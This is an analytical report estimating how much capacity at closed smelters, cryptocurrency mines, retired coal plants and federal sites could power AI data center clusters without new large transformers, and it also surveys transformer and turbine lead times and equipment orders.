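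Alcoa's earlier sales were similar. It closed the Eastalco smelter in Maryland in 2010 and sold the land in 2021 for $100 million to developers of a data center campus. By then it had cleaned up and graded the 2,100-acre property, so the smelter's transformers were very probably gone. The buyers could have reused at most the grid connection.

New Madrid, a Missouri smelter that Alcoa never owned, has the best chance of having working transformers. Magnitude 7 Metals ran it until January 2024, when it shut the smelter after failing to renew a power contract. According to Bell, many people in the industry thought it could restart. New Madrid may therefore have usable transformers but no secure power supply, the reverse of Duane Arnold's problem. A cluster developer who could pay more for electricity than an aluminum company might secure power there without ordering a transformer, if the smelter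 has main transformers with a medium-voltage output.

### Cryptocurrency mines

A large cryptocurrency mine resembles an AI cluster electrically much more than a smelter does. It consists of thousands of small computers that run on alternating current at a few hundred volts, so its main transformers already lower the transmission voltage to a medium voltage for distribution around the site. These transformers are also fairly new, because few large mines in the United States are more than about ten years old.

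Cryptocurrency mines usually have little redundancy, because a miner who loses power for a week loses only that week's revenue, and spare transformers are rarely worth their price. A mine with three 140 MVA transformers, for example, can deliver 399 MW at a power factor of 0.95. If one fails, the other two can carry 266 MW, so a data center built to the N-1 rule could use only two-thirds of the mine's capacity unless the operator bought a fourth 140 MVA unit. The existing three would not need to be replaced with better ones.

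The operator can avoid even the fourth transformer by keeping part of the mine. The cluster would take 266 MW and the mining machines the remaining 133 MW. If a transformer failed, the operator would switch off the mining machines to keep the cluster running at full load. This arrangement needs no new large transformer, and the site might still look like a bitcoin mine from outside.

Alcoa began shutting its smelter in Rockdale, Texas, in 2008, closed it permanently in 2017 and sold the site in 2021 for $240 million. Riot Platforms, which mines bitcoin at Rockdale, later bought 200 acres and signed a ten-year data center lease with the chip designer AMD. Bell reports that the lease could expand to 200 MW of computing equipment. At the overhead ratio of 1.23 from the H100 design load, the total would be about 247 MW, or 260 MVA. Riot's mine has drawn several hundred megawatts, so its transformers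 could probably supply AMD if Riot turned off enough mining machines. Bell attributes the site's appeal to its grid connection and water rights, but that doesn't establish whether Riot will reuse the mine's transformers or add new ones for AMD, which expects fewer interruptions than a mine does.

The bitcoin mine at Susquehanna is the better-documented conversion. It is only a partial reuse, because Amazon can take over the mine's share of the existing substations but also needs a new substation.

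Most of the cost of a conversion is in the buildings and equipment that the transformer supplies, and the transformer itself is a small expense by comparison. Mining machines often sit in simple sheds with fans, while AI servers need liquid cooling, backup batteries and denser wiring. For Hawesville, TeraWulf puts the cost of its buildings and site equipment at $9.5 million to $10 million per megawatt of computing load, in line with its experience at Lake Mariner, a New York campus where it also mines bitcoin.

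### Factories, coal mines and an enrichment plant

Ordinary factories seldom have enough power to meet much of a large data center's demand. The best-known reused factory is xAI's first data center in Memphis, Tennessee, which opened in 2024 in a former Electrolux appliance plant. Reusing the building saved construction time, but an appliance plant needs only a small fraction of the electricity that a large computing cluster does. xAI brought in mobile gas turbines to cover the shortfall, and the site needed a new substation, so almost all of its power supply was added for the data center.

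Hoptown Chronicle lists several larger candidates in Kentucky besides Hawesville. A developer based in Spain is considering the former AK Steel mill in the state's northeast for a 2 GW campus. That is about four times the load of the Hawesville smelter, and few steel mills have ever drawn nearly that much power. Even if every transformer at the mill still works, most of the campus would need new ones.

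In Bell County, another developer wanted to use more than 300 MW of transmission capacity left over from inactive coal mines, until the county temporarily banned data center construction. Coal mines run mostly on alternating current, so their transformers would suit a data center. But that capacity came from more than one mine, and each would have had its own fairly small substation. A developer could reuse the regional lines, but a single large cluster would probably need a new substation.

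The former uranium enrichment plant at Paducah is the strongest industrial candidate on paper. It could draw more than 3 GW before it closed in 2013, and the US Department of Energy plans a 1.8 GW data center there with new gas-fired power plants nearby. The plant used gaseous diffusion, in which electric motors pumped uranium gas through thousands of barriers. The motors ran on alternating current, so the main transformers had to produce a medium voltage that a data center could use. If all the transformers had survived, they could in principle carry much more than the planned 1.8 GW.

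Paducah's mayor, George Bray, said the power infrastructure is "still available", but he was promoting the site and didn't distinguish lines from transformers. The plant began operating in the 1950s, so any original transformers are older than Hawesville's. The decision to build new power plants nearby also suggests that the old connection, or the electricity available through it, isn't enough by itself.

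Each site's grade below reflects the strongest claim that the evidence supports. The second column mixes contracted, planned and estimated megawatts, so adding them up would be misleading.

| Site | Megawatts | What the figure measures | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawesville, smelter | 482 | Contracted maximum load | Grid connection; transformers not established |
| Massena East, smelter | About 150 | Former load, estimated | Grid connection, if a sale goes ahead |
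| Eastalco, smelter | Not disclosed | – | Grid connection at most |
| Rockdale, smelter and bitcoin mine | 200 | Possible computing load under the AMD lease | Grid connection; full or partial reuse of the mine's transformers possible |
| Susquehanna, bitcoin mine | 200 | Capacity reserved for the mine | Partial reuse with additions |
| Memphis, appliance factory | Not disclosed | – | Building and a small connection; new substation |
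| AK Steel, steel mill | 2,000 | Planned campus | Partial reuse at most |
| Bell County, coal mines | More than 300 | Leftover transmission capacity | Grid connection; construction ban |
| Paducah, enrichment plant | 1,800 | Planned data center | Not established |

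## Site inventories: how much capacity could be used without a new large transformer

Susquehanna is the only individual site where large transformers clearly went from another use to serving an AI campus. At most of the others, nobody has said publicly what happened to the transformers. National inventories cover far more sites and give far larger totals, from tens to hundreds of gigawatts. But most were compiled for other purposes, such as finding sites for new reactors or solar farms, and none of their totals measures usable transformer capacity.

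### Federal land and RAND's ranking of 22 sites

RAND's *Evaluating Potential Artificial Intelligence Energy Capacity at Different Data Center Sites* (2026) examines where the United States could power very large AI data centers by 2030. It assesses 17 Department of Energy sites, two private centers and three retired plants on energy supply, the energy system, supporting infrastructure, environmental factors, and governance and community considerations. Most sites showed moderate potential. The highest ranked were the Stargate data center campus and the Pantex nuclear weapons plant, both in Texas, and the Kansas City National Security Campus in Missouri, which makes weapons components.

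RAND concludes that reusing existing infrastructure is key to meeting AI's power needs. But its ranking can't be converted into megawatts because it combines five kinds of criteria, so a site with a supportive county and plenty of water may rank above one with a better substation. Stargate is also a poor example of spare capacity, because its developers are already building it for AI.

The Department of Energy published a list of 16 candidate sites for data centers, and Bisnow's *Energy Department Identifies Federal Land For Data Centers, Power Plants* reported that the department had picked four: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. The department is mainly offering land. Idaho has about 44,000 acres available and Savannah River has 3,103, according to the American Nuclear Society's *DOE, NNSA open process to select energy suppliers for AI data centers* (2025).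 Developers have to secure their own agreements to connect to a utility, so the list doesn't include interconnection capacity.

When site inventories include megawatt figures, the figures describe plans. RCR Wireless' *Where are the 16 data center, AI infra federal sites?* lists a possible 1,000 MW campus at Argonne, near Chicago, and reports that a new 750 MW gas plant could power one at Brookhaven on Long Island.

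The two former uranium enrichment plants on the list, Paducah in Kentucky and Portsmouth in Ohio, are the most likely to have had large transformers with a medium-voltage output. Developers have now claimed both sites. At Paducah, the new gas plants could supply up to 2 GW, enough for the 1.8 GW campus planned for 2032, according to POWER's *Brookfield, NextEra to Develop $100B Data Center Campus at DOE's Paducah Site*. At Portsmouth, the plan is for 10 GW of new generation, according to the Department of Energy's *Powering America’s AI Future*.

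*Accelerating Large-Scale Grid Infrastructure Projects to Win the AI Race*, an earlier RAND paper (Arciniegas Rueda, Bain et al., 2025), rated Portsmouth and Georgia's Wansley power plant site as medium-potential data center sites that federal investment could improve. It rated the Rockport coal plant in Indiana as the most feasible single site for adding power to the grid, with an estimated 4.2 GW of firm capacity by 2030. That figure is for generation, and Rockport's two existing units produce about 2.6 GW. At least 1.6 GW would therefore have to come from new equipment, which would need new transformers of matching capacity.

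### Gas plants with room on their grid connections

The energy research group RMI looked for places where a data center could start quickly without adding to other customers' bills. In RMI's *How “Power Couples” Can Help the United States*, a Power Couple is a large load paired with new solar, wind and batteries near an existing generator with a grid connection. The new equipment supplies most of the load and sends its surplus to the grid through the generator's connection. The generator continues to serve the grid and supplies the data center when the new equipment falls short.

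RMI modeled gas plants larger than 150 MW that began operating in 2000 or later. The data center's load had to be constant and less than 75 percent of the gas plant's capacity, and the site needed suitable land for solar within 10 km. The combination had to meet the load in every hour when tested against 15 years of weather, without running the gas plant more than in the past. It also couldn't rely on the gas plant during the 25 hours of greatest grid stress in any year.

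Sites that passed could support more than 50 GW of load at under $200 per megawatt-hour, and more than 30 GW at under $100. On average, 88 percent of the energy was carbon-free. St. John's *A new way to power data centers* reports that the total came from about 160 plants. The average load is therefore about 310 MW, enough for 240,000 H100s at the 1.31 kW each used for the earlier sites. The article also cites estimates that Microsoft may be paying over $100 per megawatt-hour for power from Crane, so the cheaper part of RMI's range is within what some technology companies will pay.

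Existing connections could support these 50 GW of load, mostly with power from new generation. RMI's study doesn't cover transformers, but the circuit suggests that most sites would need new ones. Solar farms and batteries commonly collect power at 34.5 kV, which a data center can use directly. The site has to raise the voltage to the gas plant's transmission voltage to export surplus power, and lower it to receive backup from the gas plant. One transformer can do both, but the site didn't need it before the data center arrived. Backup for a 310 MW load takes about 330 MVA of transformer capacity, and backup for the whole 50 GW would take nearly 53,000 MVA, not counting spares.

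A designer could avoid some of this by adding batteries or splitting the capacity into units below 100 MVA. Otherwise, a large program of Power Couples would increase orders for large transformers.

Data centers also have only partial permission to use this capacity. RMI points out that federal rules let new generators use an existing plant's spare grid access, but that no consistent process speeds up the connection of a load that brings its own supply. In many places, a private wire that crosses a public road would break laws protecting the local utility.

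St. John reports a much larger number from the think tank GridLab and the University of California, Berkeley, which found that existing connections could support nearly 700 GW of new generation. St. John calls this a theoretical maximum, and GridLab's executive director, Ric O'Connell, said that 10 percent of it over a decade would be a "screaming success". *Existing power plants sharing grid access with new resources can lower costs* (Paliwal and Phadke, 2025), a working paper that has not been peer reviewed, argues that sharing connections could double generating capacity in the PJM region. Both studies count room to send power into the grid, but a solar farm that uses a gas plant's idle connection at noon adds no step-down capacity at the site.

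### Coal plants, reactors, smelters and mines

Coal plants make up the largest group of closed sites. The American Public Power Association's *Americas Electricity Generation Capacity 2026 Update* (2026) counts 87,286 MW of coal capacity retired since 2017 and nearly 52,000 MW due to retire through 2030. These figures measure the generators' output, which is a fair guide to the plants' former export capacity, but they don't identify who now holds the rights to that capacity.

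The planned retirements are uncertain. *U.S. coal-fired generating capacity retired in 2025 was the least* (2026), from the US Energy Information Administration (EIA), shows that at the start of 2025 owners planned to retire 8.5 GW of coal that year. They retired 2.6 GW, postponed 4.8 GW and canceled 1.1 GW. If owners carried out the same share of the retirements planned through 2030, only about 16 GW would close. The American Public Power Association, using a commercial database, puts 2025 coal retirements higher, at nearly 3.5 GW. EIA's *Retirement delays of U.S. electric generating capacity may continue in 2026* (2026) lists about 11 GW of planned retirements of all kinds for 2026, 58 percent of it coal, and says owners may delay again.

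The research firm Enverus estimates that developers could convert at least 70 GW of retired coal capacity to cleaner generation, according to Blum. He equates this to almost 100 data centers, or about 700 MW each. But the estimate covers replacement power plants, and the data centers they supply could be anywhere on the grid. PNNL likewise describes three ways to reuse a coal plant's connection, one of which serves only new generators.

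Data Center Dynamics' *Nuclear and coal power sites in the US could host 269GW* describes a Department of Energy study of where more reactors could be built. The study found space for up to 95 GW at operating and recently retired nuclear plants and for 128 to 174 GW at 145 coal sites. The 269 GW total uses the top of the coal range. All of it is potential generation, and each new reactor would need its own step-up transformer.

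The 94 reactors operating in the United States have about 97 GW of capacity. Their main transformers are in use, and a data center connected on the high-voltage side needs its own transformer, as at Susquehanna. If each reactor's auxiliary transformers had 10 MW of spare capacity, the total would be almost 1 GW, but the 10 MW at each reactor would power only about 7,600 H100s.

National lists of closed smelters usually give aluminum output or acreage rather than electrical load. Five sites have enough information for a rough estimate of their former or contracted load: Hawesville, Intalco, Massena East, Alcoa's Tennessee smelter and New Madrid, which could make about 263,000 metric tons of aluminum a year. Their loads total about 2.1 GW. This is power that the smelters drew or that a utility has agreed to deliver, so it is closer to a data center's needs than a coal plant's export limit is.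 The total doesn't show whether a site had main transformers with a medium-voltage output.

Cryptocurrency mines are the best electrical match because they already step power down for computers. In February 2024 EIA identified 137 of them in the United States and found a combined maximum demand of about 10.3 GW for the 101 whose size it could establish, an average of only 102 MW each. The count covers real loads but is out of date, because owners have since built new mines and converted others to AI.

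### Why the totals can't be added

These estimates can't be added together to show how much spare capacity there is for data centers. The 700 GW of shared connections, 269 GW of reactor sites, 87 GW of retired coal, 52 GW of planned retirements, Enverus's 70 GW and RMI's 50 GW total more than 1,200 GW, which is close to the combined capacity of all power plants in the United States.

| Inventory | Figure | What it counts | Overlap or competing use |
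|---|---|---|---|
| RAND | 22 sites | Overall suitability | Stargate already under development |
| Department of Energy list | 16 sites | Land | Developers have claimed Paducah and Portsmouth |
| RMI | More than 50 GW | Load that mostly new generation could serve | Probably inside GridLab's total |
| GridLab and UC Berkeley | Nearly 700 GW | Interconnection capacity for new generators | Plants that still use their connections |
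| American Public Power Association | 87 GW | Coal generation retired since 2017 | Many sites already redeveloped |
| Enverus | At least 70 GW | Retired coal capacity suitable for new generation | Largely the same coal plants |
| Reactor siting study | Up to 269 GW | Potential new nuclear generation | Coal plants again, plus operating reactors |
| EIA mine count | 10.3 GW | Maximum demand of 101 mines | Many still mining |
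| Five closed smelters | 2.1 GW | Former or contracted load | Hawesville leased for AI |

Several industries want the same coal plants. Besides the gas projects at Homer City and Shippingport, Blum mentions wind, solar and batteries replacing a coal plant in Sherburne County, Minnesota, and a TerraPower reactor that will use the Naughton plant's connections. *A Framework for Evaluating the Siting of Fusion Power* (2026) finds that fusion companies have chosen or are studying the retired coal sites at Bull Run in Tennessee and Centralia in Washington. A third fusion project, in Chesterfield County, Virginia, is near a retired coal plant but may not be on its land.

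A new power plant and a data center can share a site, but they compete for the old transformers. If a gas turbine takes over a coal unit's step-up transformer to export power, that transformer can't run in reverse to supply the data center while the turbine is generating.

### From grid connections to working transformers

The only way to get from these inventories to usable transformer capacity is to start with the connections and remove what a data center couldn't use:

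usable power = interconnection capacity × a × b × c × d × e,

where a is the share with transformers in place that could step power down, b the share of those with a usable output voltage, c the share of those in working condition, d the fraction that remains after keeping a spare under the N-1 rule, and e the share that isn't already in use or promised to someone else. Each share applies only to what passed the earlier steps, so the calculation doesn't assume that the steps are independent.

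At documented sites, about 200 MW could be used without a new large transformer, all of it at Susquehanna. The bitcoin mine's share of the substations there meets every condition. The transformers are a few years old, the reported capacity is redundant, and Talen has agreed to end the mine's lease. The second stage, below 69 kV, can use smaller transformers. The rest of the capacity Amazon took over doesn't count as reuse because it was always meant for data centers.

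The transformers at two more sites might qualify. If Hawesville's old transformers can carry the site's 482 MW, and Riot can supply AMD's possible 247 MW at Rockdale from the mine's transformers, the total rises to about 930 MW. Neither is established, so the lower bound excludes both amounts.

An upper scenario requires guesses because nobody has surveyed the transformers at closed plants. The scenario below is deliberately generous. It starts with the retired coal capacity, the five smelters and the mines in EIA's count, three groups that barely overlap.

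| Step | Retired coal plants | Closed smelters | Cryptocurrency mines | Total left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting capacity | 87.3 GW | 2.1 GW | 10.3 GW | 99.7 GW |
| Transformers in place | 50% | 75% | 100% | 55.5 GW |
| Usable voltage | 80% | 75% | 100% | 46.4 GW |
| Working condition | 50% | 75% | 90% | 27.6 GW |
| Capacity left under N-1 | 67% | 100% | 67% | 18.7 GW |
| Not in use or promised | 50% | 100% | 50% | 9.8 GW |
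| Result | 5.8 GW | 0.9 GW | 3.1 GW | 9.8 GW |

The coal column assumes that half the capacity still has its main transformers. The 80 percent for voltage assumes that most operators would run step-up transformers in reverse and build data halls to take power at generator voltage, which no documented cluster has done. The column also assumes that half of those transformers could carry full load for years. The two-thirds figure assumes that a plant has three equal transformers and keeps one as a spare, but many plants have only one or two. The last step assumes that other projects have claimed half the remaining sites.

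The smelter shares deduct capacity for some removed transformers, some rectifiers fed directly from the transmission line, and some worn-out units. They deduct nothing for redundancy because smelters often kept spares. The remaining 0.9 GW is about the combined load of Hawesville and New Madrid, the two sites with the best prospects. The mines' transformers are mostly new and at the right voltage, but the scenario assumes that owners of only half the capacity would give up mining.

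All three columns also assume that the grid can deliver the full starting capacity, which is a big assumption for coal plants because their agreements covered exporting power to the grid. *Siting and Curtailment Depth Limit the Grid Headroom Available* (2026) modeled whether existing power plants could supply the 49 GW of new data center load projected for 2030 if the data centers gave up no more than 0.1 percent of their annual energy, or about nine hours at full load. Six regions fell short: the South Atlantic, Texas, the Ohio Valley, the Pacific, and the eastern and northern parts of MISO. A cluster in one of these regions might have to wait for new generation even if it had all the old transformers it needed. The model served the new load mainly by running existing coal and gas plants more, which would give their owners a reason to keep them open.

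The Salata Institute's *Making room for data centers without derailing the energy transition* (2026) describes a study by Le Xie and colleagues at Harvard that added loads of 1 or 2 GW to a synthetic grid resembling Texas. The number of viable locations rose by 9 to 21 percent if the data centers agreed to cut or shift demand when the grid was under stress. The model contains no real substations, so it can't show which of those locations have transformers.

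On-site solar panels and batteries can also let a grid connection support a larger load. In *Minimizing Grid Interconnection Capacity Requirements for AI Data Centers*, Butt, Fatima and Li (2026) calculated how far a developer could reduce a data center's maximum draw from the grid by spending $100 million on this equipment. They found reductions of about 6 percent for a steady load and up to 13.3 percent for one that rises and falls over the day. At those rates, a 480 MW connection could support a load of roughly 510 to 550 MW, although a site that large would probably need a bigger budget for the same effect. Solar panels and batteries on the medium-voltage side also reduce the load on the step-down transformer, so an operator could use them to run a slightly larger cluster on old equipment.

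The scenario excludes coal retirements planned through 2030 and connections at the generator terminals of running plants. If owners retired all 52 GW of coal capacity as planned and the same shares applied, another 3.5 GW would become usable, or about 1.1 GW if retirements continued at their 2025 pace. Connections at generator terminals need no large transformer in principle, but the engineers who studied one at a reactor rejected it.

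### How many clusters that would power

The table converts each case to H100s. A newer accelerator that draws 2 kW needs about 2.47 kW once cooling and other overhead are included. The documented 200 MW would power about 81,000 of these newer chips, and the upper scenario's 9.8 GW would power about 4 million, though each chip is faster than an H100.

| Case | Power | H100s | 1 GW clusters, if the power were at one place |
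|---|---|---|---|
| Documented reuse | 0.2 GW | 153,000 | 0.2 |
| With Hawesville and Rockdale | 0.93 GW | 709,000 | 0.9 |
| Upper scenario | 9.8 GW | 7,500,000 | 9.8 |

Newkirk and colleagues put the largest existing data centers at hundreds of megawatts, and the Harvard study's 1 and 2 GW loads match some of the largest projects now being planned. Compared with these, the documented capacity would support a sizable cluster, but not one of the largest.

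The power in the upper scenario is too scattered to support ten 1 GW clusters. An average mine in EIA's count could supply about 68 MW with one of its three transformers in reserve, enough for 52,000 H100s. A buyer could combine dozens of such sites into a frontier-scale cluster only if the training software could work across long distances. Mines of this size also matter less for the transformer signal, since a new 68 MW site doesn't need a 100 MVA transformer.

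Coal plants are better suited to big clusters. In the scenario, about 8.7 GW of coal capacity passes every test apart from redundancy, and keeping a spare reduces this to 5.8 GW. If the plants that pass are all 1.5 GW, they could hold five or six 1 GW clusters. If they average 500 MW, they would provide about seventeen sites of 330 MW each. Sites of that size are comparable to many large data centers running today but too small for the campuses now being planned.

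Even the upper scenario equals only 15 to 26 percent of the average load projected for all US data centers in 2028, and the documented capacity equals at most half a percent. The Belfer Center cites a Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimate that US data centers used 176 terawatt-hours in 2023, an average load of 20 GW, and will use 325 to 580 terawatt-hours in 2028, an average of 37 to 66 GW. These totals include ordinary data centers as well as those used for AI. If AI accounted for half of the 2028 load, the upper scenario would equal 30 to 53 percent of the AI portion.

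Average load is lower than the capacity that serves it, so the true shares of capacity are somewhat smaller. The upper scenario equals 20 percent of the 49 GW of new peak load projected for 2030.

Existing sites therefore probably have the land and grid connections for several frontier-scale clusters. Even a tenth of the retired coal capacity is more than 8 GW. A single state-backed program or well-funded company would need only a few good sites, so the fact that most sites are unsuitable does little to rule out one secret cluster.

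But the records fit better with the view that few sites have the right transformers. Both reactor owners whose transformer decisions are known bought new units, Amazon still needs a new substation, and the developers at the enrichment plants plan to generate their own power. A developer who is free to choose among sites also has other reasons to buy new equipment, such as better efficiency and a warranty.

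The range from 0.2 to 9.8 GW is wide mostly because of the retired coal plants, which contribute 59 percent of the upper figure. If a quarter of them still had main transformers, instead of half, their contribution would fall to 2.9 GW and the total to 6.9 GW. If the share of those transformers in working condition also halved, the total would be about 5.4 GW. A random sample of around 43 retired coal plants would be enough to estimate the share that still have transformers to within 15 percentage points. Satellite images might show whether the transformers are still there, but someone would have to test them to find out if they work.

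### Power plants in France and smelters in China

France has no close equivalent to the American inventories, but the state-owned power company EDF has published a smaller figure. In February 2025 it offered developers four sites on its own land with about 2 GW of available power in total. That is interconnection capacity, enough for about 1.5 million H100s. EDF was advertising land and a fast connection, and the 2 GW figure doesn't measure how much step-down equipment the sites have.

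If EDF's sites resembled the American coal plants in the upper scenario, and all were available for data centers, they could supply about 270 MW from existing transformers. This is only an illustration, because average shares are unreliable for just four sites. The true figure could be several hundred megawatts if one site has a good substation, or zero if all four have only lines and land.

China has far more industrial load of this kind. Its smelters make more than 40 million metric tons of aluminum a year and draw over 60 GW on average, if each ton takes 13.5 megawatt-hours. At that rate, a smelter making 500,000 tons a year would draw about 770 MW, more than any of the closed American smelters. Many Chinese smelters also have their own coal plants, so a cluster that took one over might get its power without a new agreement with a grid company.

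Almost all of that capacity is used to make aluminum. The government limits total smelting capacity, so a company that wants a new smelter usually has to close an old one, and some have moved production from coal-powered Shandong to Yunnan, which has more hydropower. Moving a million tons of annual production would free about 1.5 GW at the old location, enough for 1.2 million H100s.

The usable share could be small even there. Large Chinese smelters commonly supply their rectifier transformers directly at 220 kV or more, and a data center can't use the output of those transformers. The coal plant's step-up transformers would still be in place, but the operator could run them in reverse only if the generators stopped and the public grid could supply the whole load.

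None of the inventories above covers closed Chinese smelters, and production figures can't show how many of them have main transformers with a medium-voltage output. China's reusable transformer capacity may therefore be anywhere from almost none to more than that of the United States.

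## Equipment market data: where an avoided order may reappear

Reusing a transformer avoids an order at one site but may not reduce total equipment orders. The order can reappear when the owner replaces the old units, a utility reroutes power, or another company builds generation for the new load. A developer may buy smaller transformers or on-site generators instead. Delivery times affect all of these choices.

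### How long buyers wait

The four-year wait that PwC's analysts gave is near the top of the range for large transformers. Most published averages come from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie, which surveys orders by utilities and developers. Its *Supply shortages and an inflexible market* gives an average wait of about 50 weeks in 2021 and 120 weeks in 2024. NIAC, citing the same analysis, gives a range for large transformers of 80 to 210 weeks, or up to about four years.

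The latest survey with a known source covers the second quarter of 2025. In Wood Mackenzie's *Making the connection* (2025), the average wait is 128 weeks for power transformers and 143 weeks for step-up transformers. Both waits had shortened since the previous quarter. But the survey groups transformers by type, not size, so the averages include many units far below 100 MVA, and a cluster's transformers could take longer.

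Higher figures for 2026 are hard to trust. Simple Thread's *The Equipment Doesn’t Wait for the Approval* gives lead times of more than 160 weeks for substation transformers, and Energy News Beat's *It Can Take Three Years to Replace a Giant Grid Transformer* gives the same number for step-up transformers, but neither names a survey as its source. The lender CoBank found in July 2026 that some grid equipment had lead times of three or four years, according to National Law Review's *The Grid's Bottleneck Isn't Just Money. It's Materials*.

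For Europe, Chen's *Industry Opportunities In Global Power Grid Construction* cites a November 2026 survey by ENTSO-E, the association of transmission operators. The table also includes gas turbines, which a developer might buy to avoid depending on the grid. The turbine figures come from an EPRI program manager cited in The Vanguard USA's *Oak Ridge report puts gas turbine waits past five years*. The 2010 figure comes from a federal trade case, according to ReliaMag's *The Aging Transformer Fleet*.

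| Equipment | Wait from order to delivery | Date | Measured or reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large power transformers, US | 5–16 months | 2010 | US trade investigators |
| Power transformers, US | 128 weeks | Mid-2025 | Wood Mackenzie |
| Step-up transformers, US | 143 weeks | Mid-2025 | Wood Mackenzie |
| Large transformers at 245–420 kV, Europe | Over 36 months | 2026 | ENTSO-E |
| Switchgear, US | 44 weeks | Mid-2025 | Wood Mackenzie |
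| Large gas turbines | Over five years | 2026 | EPRI |
| Smaller gas turbines | 18–36 months | 2026 | EPRI |

The average of 128 weeks is about 29 months, only 6 to 10 months longer than TeraWulf's schedule at Hawesville.

Some buyers get equipment sooner, as Constellation did for Crane. POWER's *Transformers in 2026* quotes Patrick Tarver, a broker who earns a margin on each sale. He denies that there is a shortage and blames the delays on utilities that buy only from familiar manufacturers. He says he can deliver a standard substation transformer of any voltage in 12 to 14 months, but he counts from the approval of the engineering drawings, which excludes the earlier design work.

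Even so, the shortage looks real. Wood Mackenzie estimates that US demand for power transformers in 2025 was 39 percent above supply, so about 28 percent of demand went unmet. Demand for step-up transformers was double the supply. Wood Mackenzie expects the shortage of step-up units to shrink from more than 700 in 2025 to 140 in 2030, as factories expand and support for renewable energy declines. Siemens Energy plans to start making large transformers in North Carolina in early 2027, and Hitachi Energy is building plants in Virginia and Mississippi that are due to open in 2028 and 2029. Reuse should therefore save less time for a cluster that opens in the early 2030s than for one that opens in 2028.

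### Why shortage encourages both reuse and early orders

If old transformers let a 480 MW site open 11 months earlier than new ones would, those months would be worth about $870 million in rent at Hawesville's rate. Four new 170 MVA transformers would cost about $66 million at Crane's estimated price per MVA, including what Constellation paid for faster delivery.

In *Supply-chain delays, rising equipment prices threaten electricity grid*, Bazilian and Baker describe two finished data centers in Silicon Valley that stand idle for lack of electrical equipment. Arciniegas Rueda and colleagues consider existing assets the most practical near-term way to sustain or add generating capacity, because permits, regulation and supply chains slow new construction. In August 2026 the White House declared a national emergency over foreign-made equipment for the US power system. If import limits follow,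 working transformers already in the country will become more valuable, which could strengthen the case for using existing assets.

A reused transformer that fails its tests may need new bushings, the insulated terminals that carry conductors through the tank wall. Patel (2026), in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*, reported in September that bushings had a two-year wait. A developer who planned to save two years by keeping an old transformer could lose most of that time if no spare bushings were available.

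The shortage also leads companies to order before they have a site. Wood Mackenzie's *Mind the gap* describes developers and utilities reserving factory production slots increasingly far ahead. *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026) reports that developers now order power equipment years before a project has a customer or final approval. Chevron ordered seven large gas turbines about two years before it signed a 20-year agreement to supply Microsoft with power from them.

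When a developer later assigns this equipment to a cluster, no manufacturer receives a new order. Stockpiling also makes later demand look lower. Wood Mackenzie's *4 years into a difficult transformers market in the US* reports that utilities stockpiled pole-mounted transformers in 2022 and 2023 and then needed far fewer. Those units are tiny, but a company that stockpiles large transformers could cause the same dip in orders.

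Companies may also order equipment that they never use. Powell argues in *How Transformer Shortages and System Dynamics Threaten America's AI Ambitions* that delays cause buyers to over-order, so manufacturers see more demand than there is. The piece is commentary and does not count duplicate orders. Still, the conditions for over-ordering exist. *Power hardware shortages are delaying AI data centre expansion, despite record investment*, Digital Watch's summary of Bloomberg's reporting, says that close to half of the US data centers planned for 2026 may face delay or cancellation.

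### Replacement, expansion and the utility's own orders

An owner who reuses old transformers may only postpone ordering new ones. How long depends more on the transformers' condition than their age, so the nameplate date alone can't predict when a replacement will be ordered. ReliaMag found that the US Department of Energy's estimate of large transformers' average age, 38 to 40 years, comes from industry testimony at a 2011 trade hearing. The department has also noted units still running after more than 70 years. An analysis of failures from 1991 to 2010 found that electrical disturbances, not age, were the leading recorded cause.

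Expansion is easier to predict, because the old transformers' ratings limit how much power the site can draw. If a 480 MW site grows to 600 MW and its transformers have no capacity to spare, the extra 120 MW needs about 126 MVA of new transformer capacity, which one large transformer or two smaller ones could supply. An observer might then see only that order, long after the cluster began running.

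A utility may also need new equipment when a data center takes reactor output that used to go to other customers. The 500/230 kV transformer that PJM lists at Susquehanna may be an example. A utility is less likely to need a transformer when a data center replaces a closed factory on the grid, as at Hawesville, where Big Rivers already had the capacity to deliver the full 482 MW. Because a new transformer might serve several customers, an order for one could confirm growth in an area without identifying the cluster.

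### Replacement generation

A new 480 MW load needs 480 MW of generation whether its own transformers are old or new. If existing power plants can run more, nobody has to order new equipment. If a power company builds two 250 MW gas turbines, it needs two step-up transformers of 294 MVA each, or 588 MVA in total. That is more than the 505 MVA of transformer capacity the data center reused.

Solar farms would require still more transformer capacity. If they produced a quarter of their capacity on average, matching the data center's annual energy use would take 1,920 MW of solar, with about 2,000 MVA of step-up transformers. Wood Mackenzie attributes most of the 274 percent growth in US demand for step-up transformers since 2019 to renewable projects, each of which needs at least one. Dvorkin (2026), an engineer at Johns Hopkins University, points out that planning models often assume such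 equipment is readily available, even though new power sources and new electricity users both need it. A plan to divert a plant's output can therefore leave out some of the equipment needed to replace that output.

Reuse doesn't add to demand for these step-up transformers, because a cluster with new step-down transformers would need the same generation. An observer can also learn little from them about the cluster's location, since the new power plant may be hundreds of miles away and belong to a company with no connection to the cluster.

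### Smaller transformers, on-site turbines and RAND's supply study

A developer can order transformers below 100 MVA instead of large ones, but official statistics may not classify them clearly. The Congressional Research Service's *Electricity Distribution Transformers* normally excludes units with an output above 600 volts from its definition of distribution transformers. An 85 MVA transformer with a 34.5 kV output therefore falls between distribution transformers and large power transformers. A record of large clusters' equipment would need a separate category for such units.

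The small transformers at the data halls are also getting harder to buy. Wood Mackenzie found that the wait for ground-mounted three-phase transformers rose from 30 to 46 weeks in a single quarter of 2025. It projects that the annual US shortage of these units will grow from about 27,500 to 43,700 by 2030. The wait for these units is shorter than for a large transformer, but it could determine when a fully reused site opens.

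On-site generation moves the orders into another market, the one for turbines. *The Power Behind AI*, by Bird, Bernhardt and colleagues at the Environmental Integrity Project, lists 74 gas plants planned for US data centers. The group campaigns for stricter pollution limits. The plants would have a total capacity of 143 GW, an average of 1.9 GW each. Of the 74, 71 would be new and three would be expansions, and all would connect directly to data centers. Texas has 32 of them and Ohio has ten. The Portsmouth project has the highest potential greenhouse gas emissions on the list, and Shippingport ranks tenth. Both projects reuse an old energy site but need new turbines.

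The list includes plants that developers have only announced, and turbine makers could not supply all of them soon. Worldwide orders for gas turbines were about 103 GW in 2025, according to The Vanguard USA, so the list's 143 GW equals nearly 17 months of global orders at that rate. Some developers may use engines instead, and others may never build their plants.

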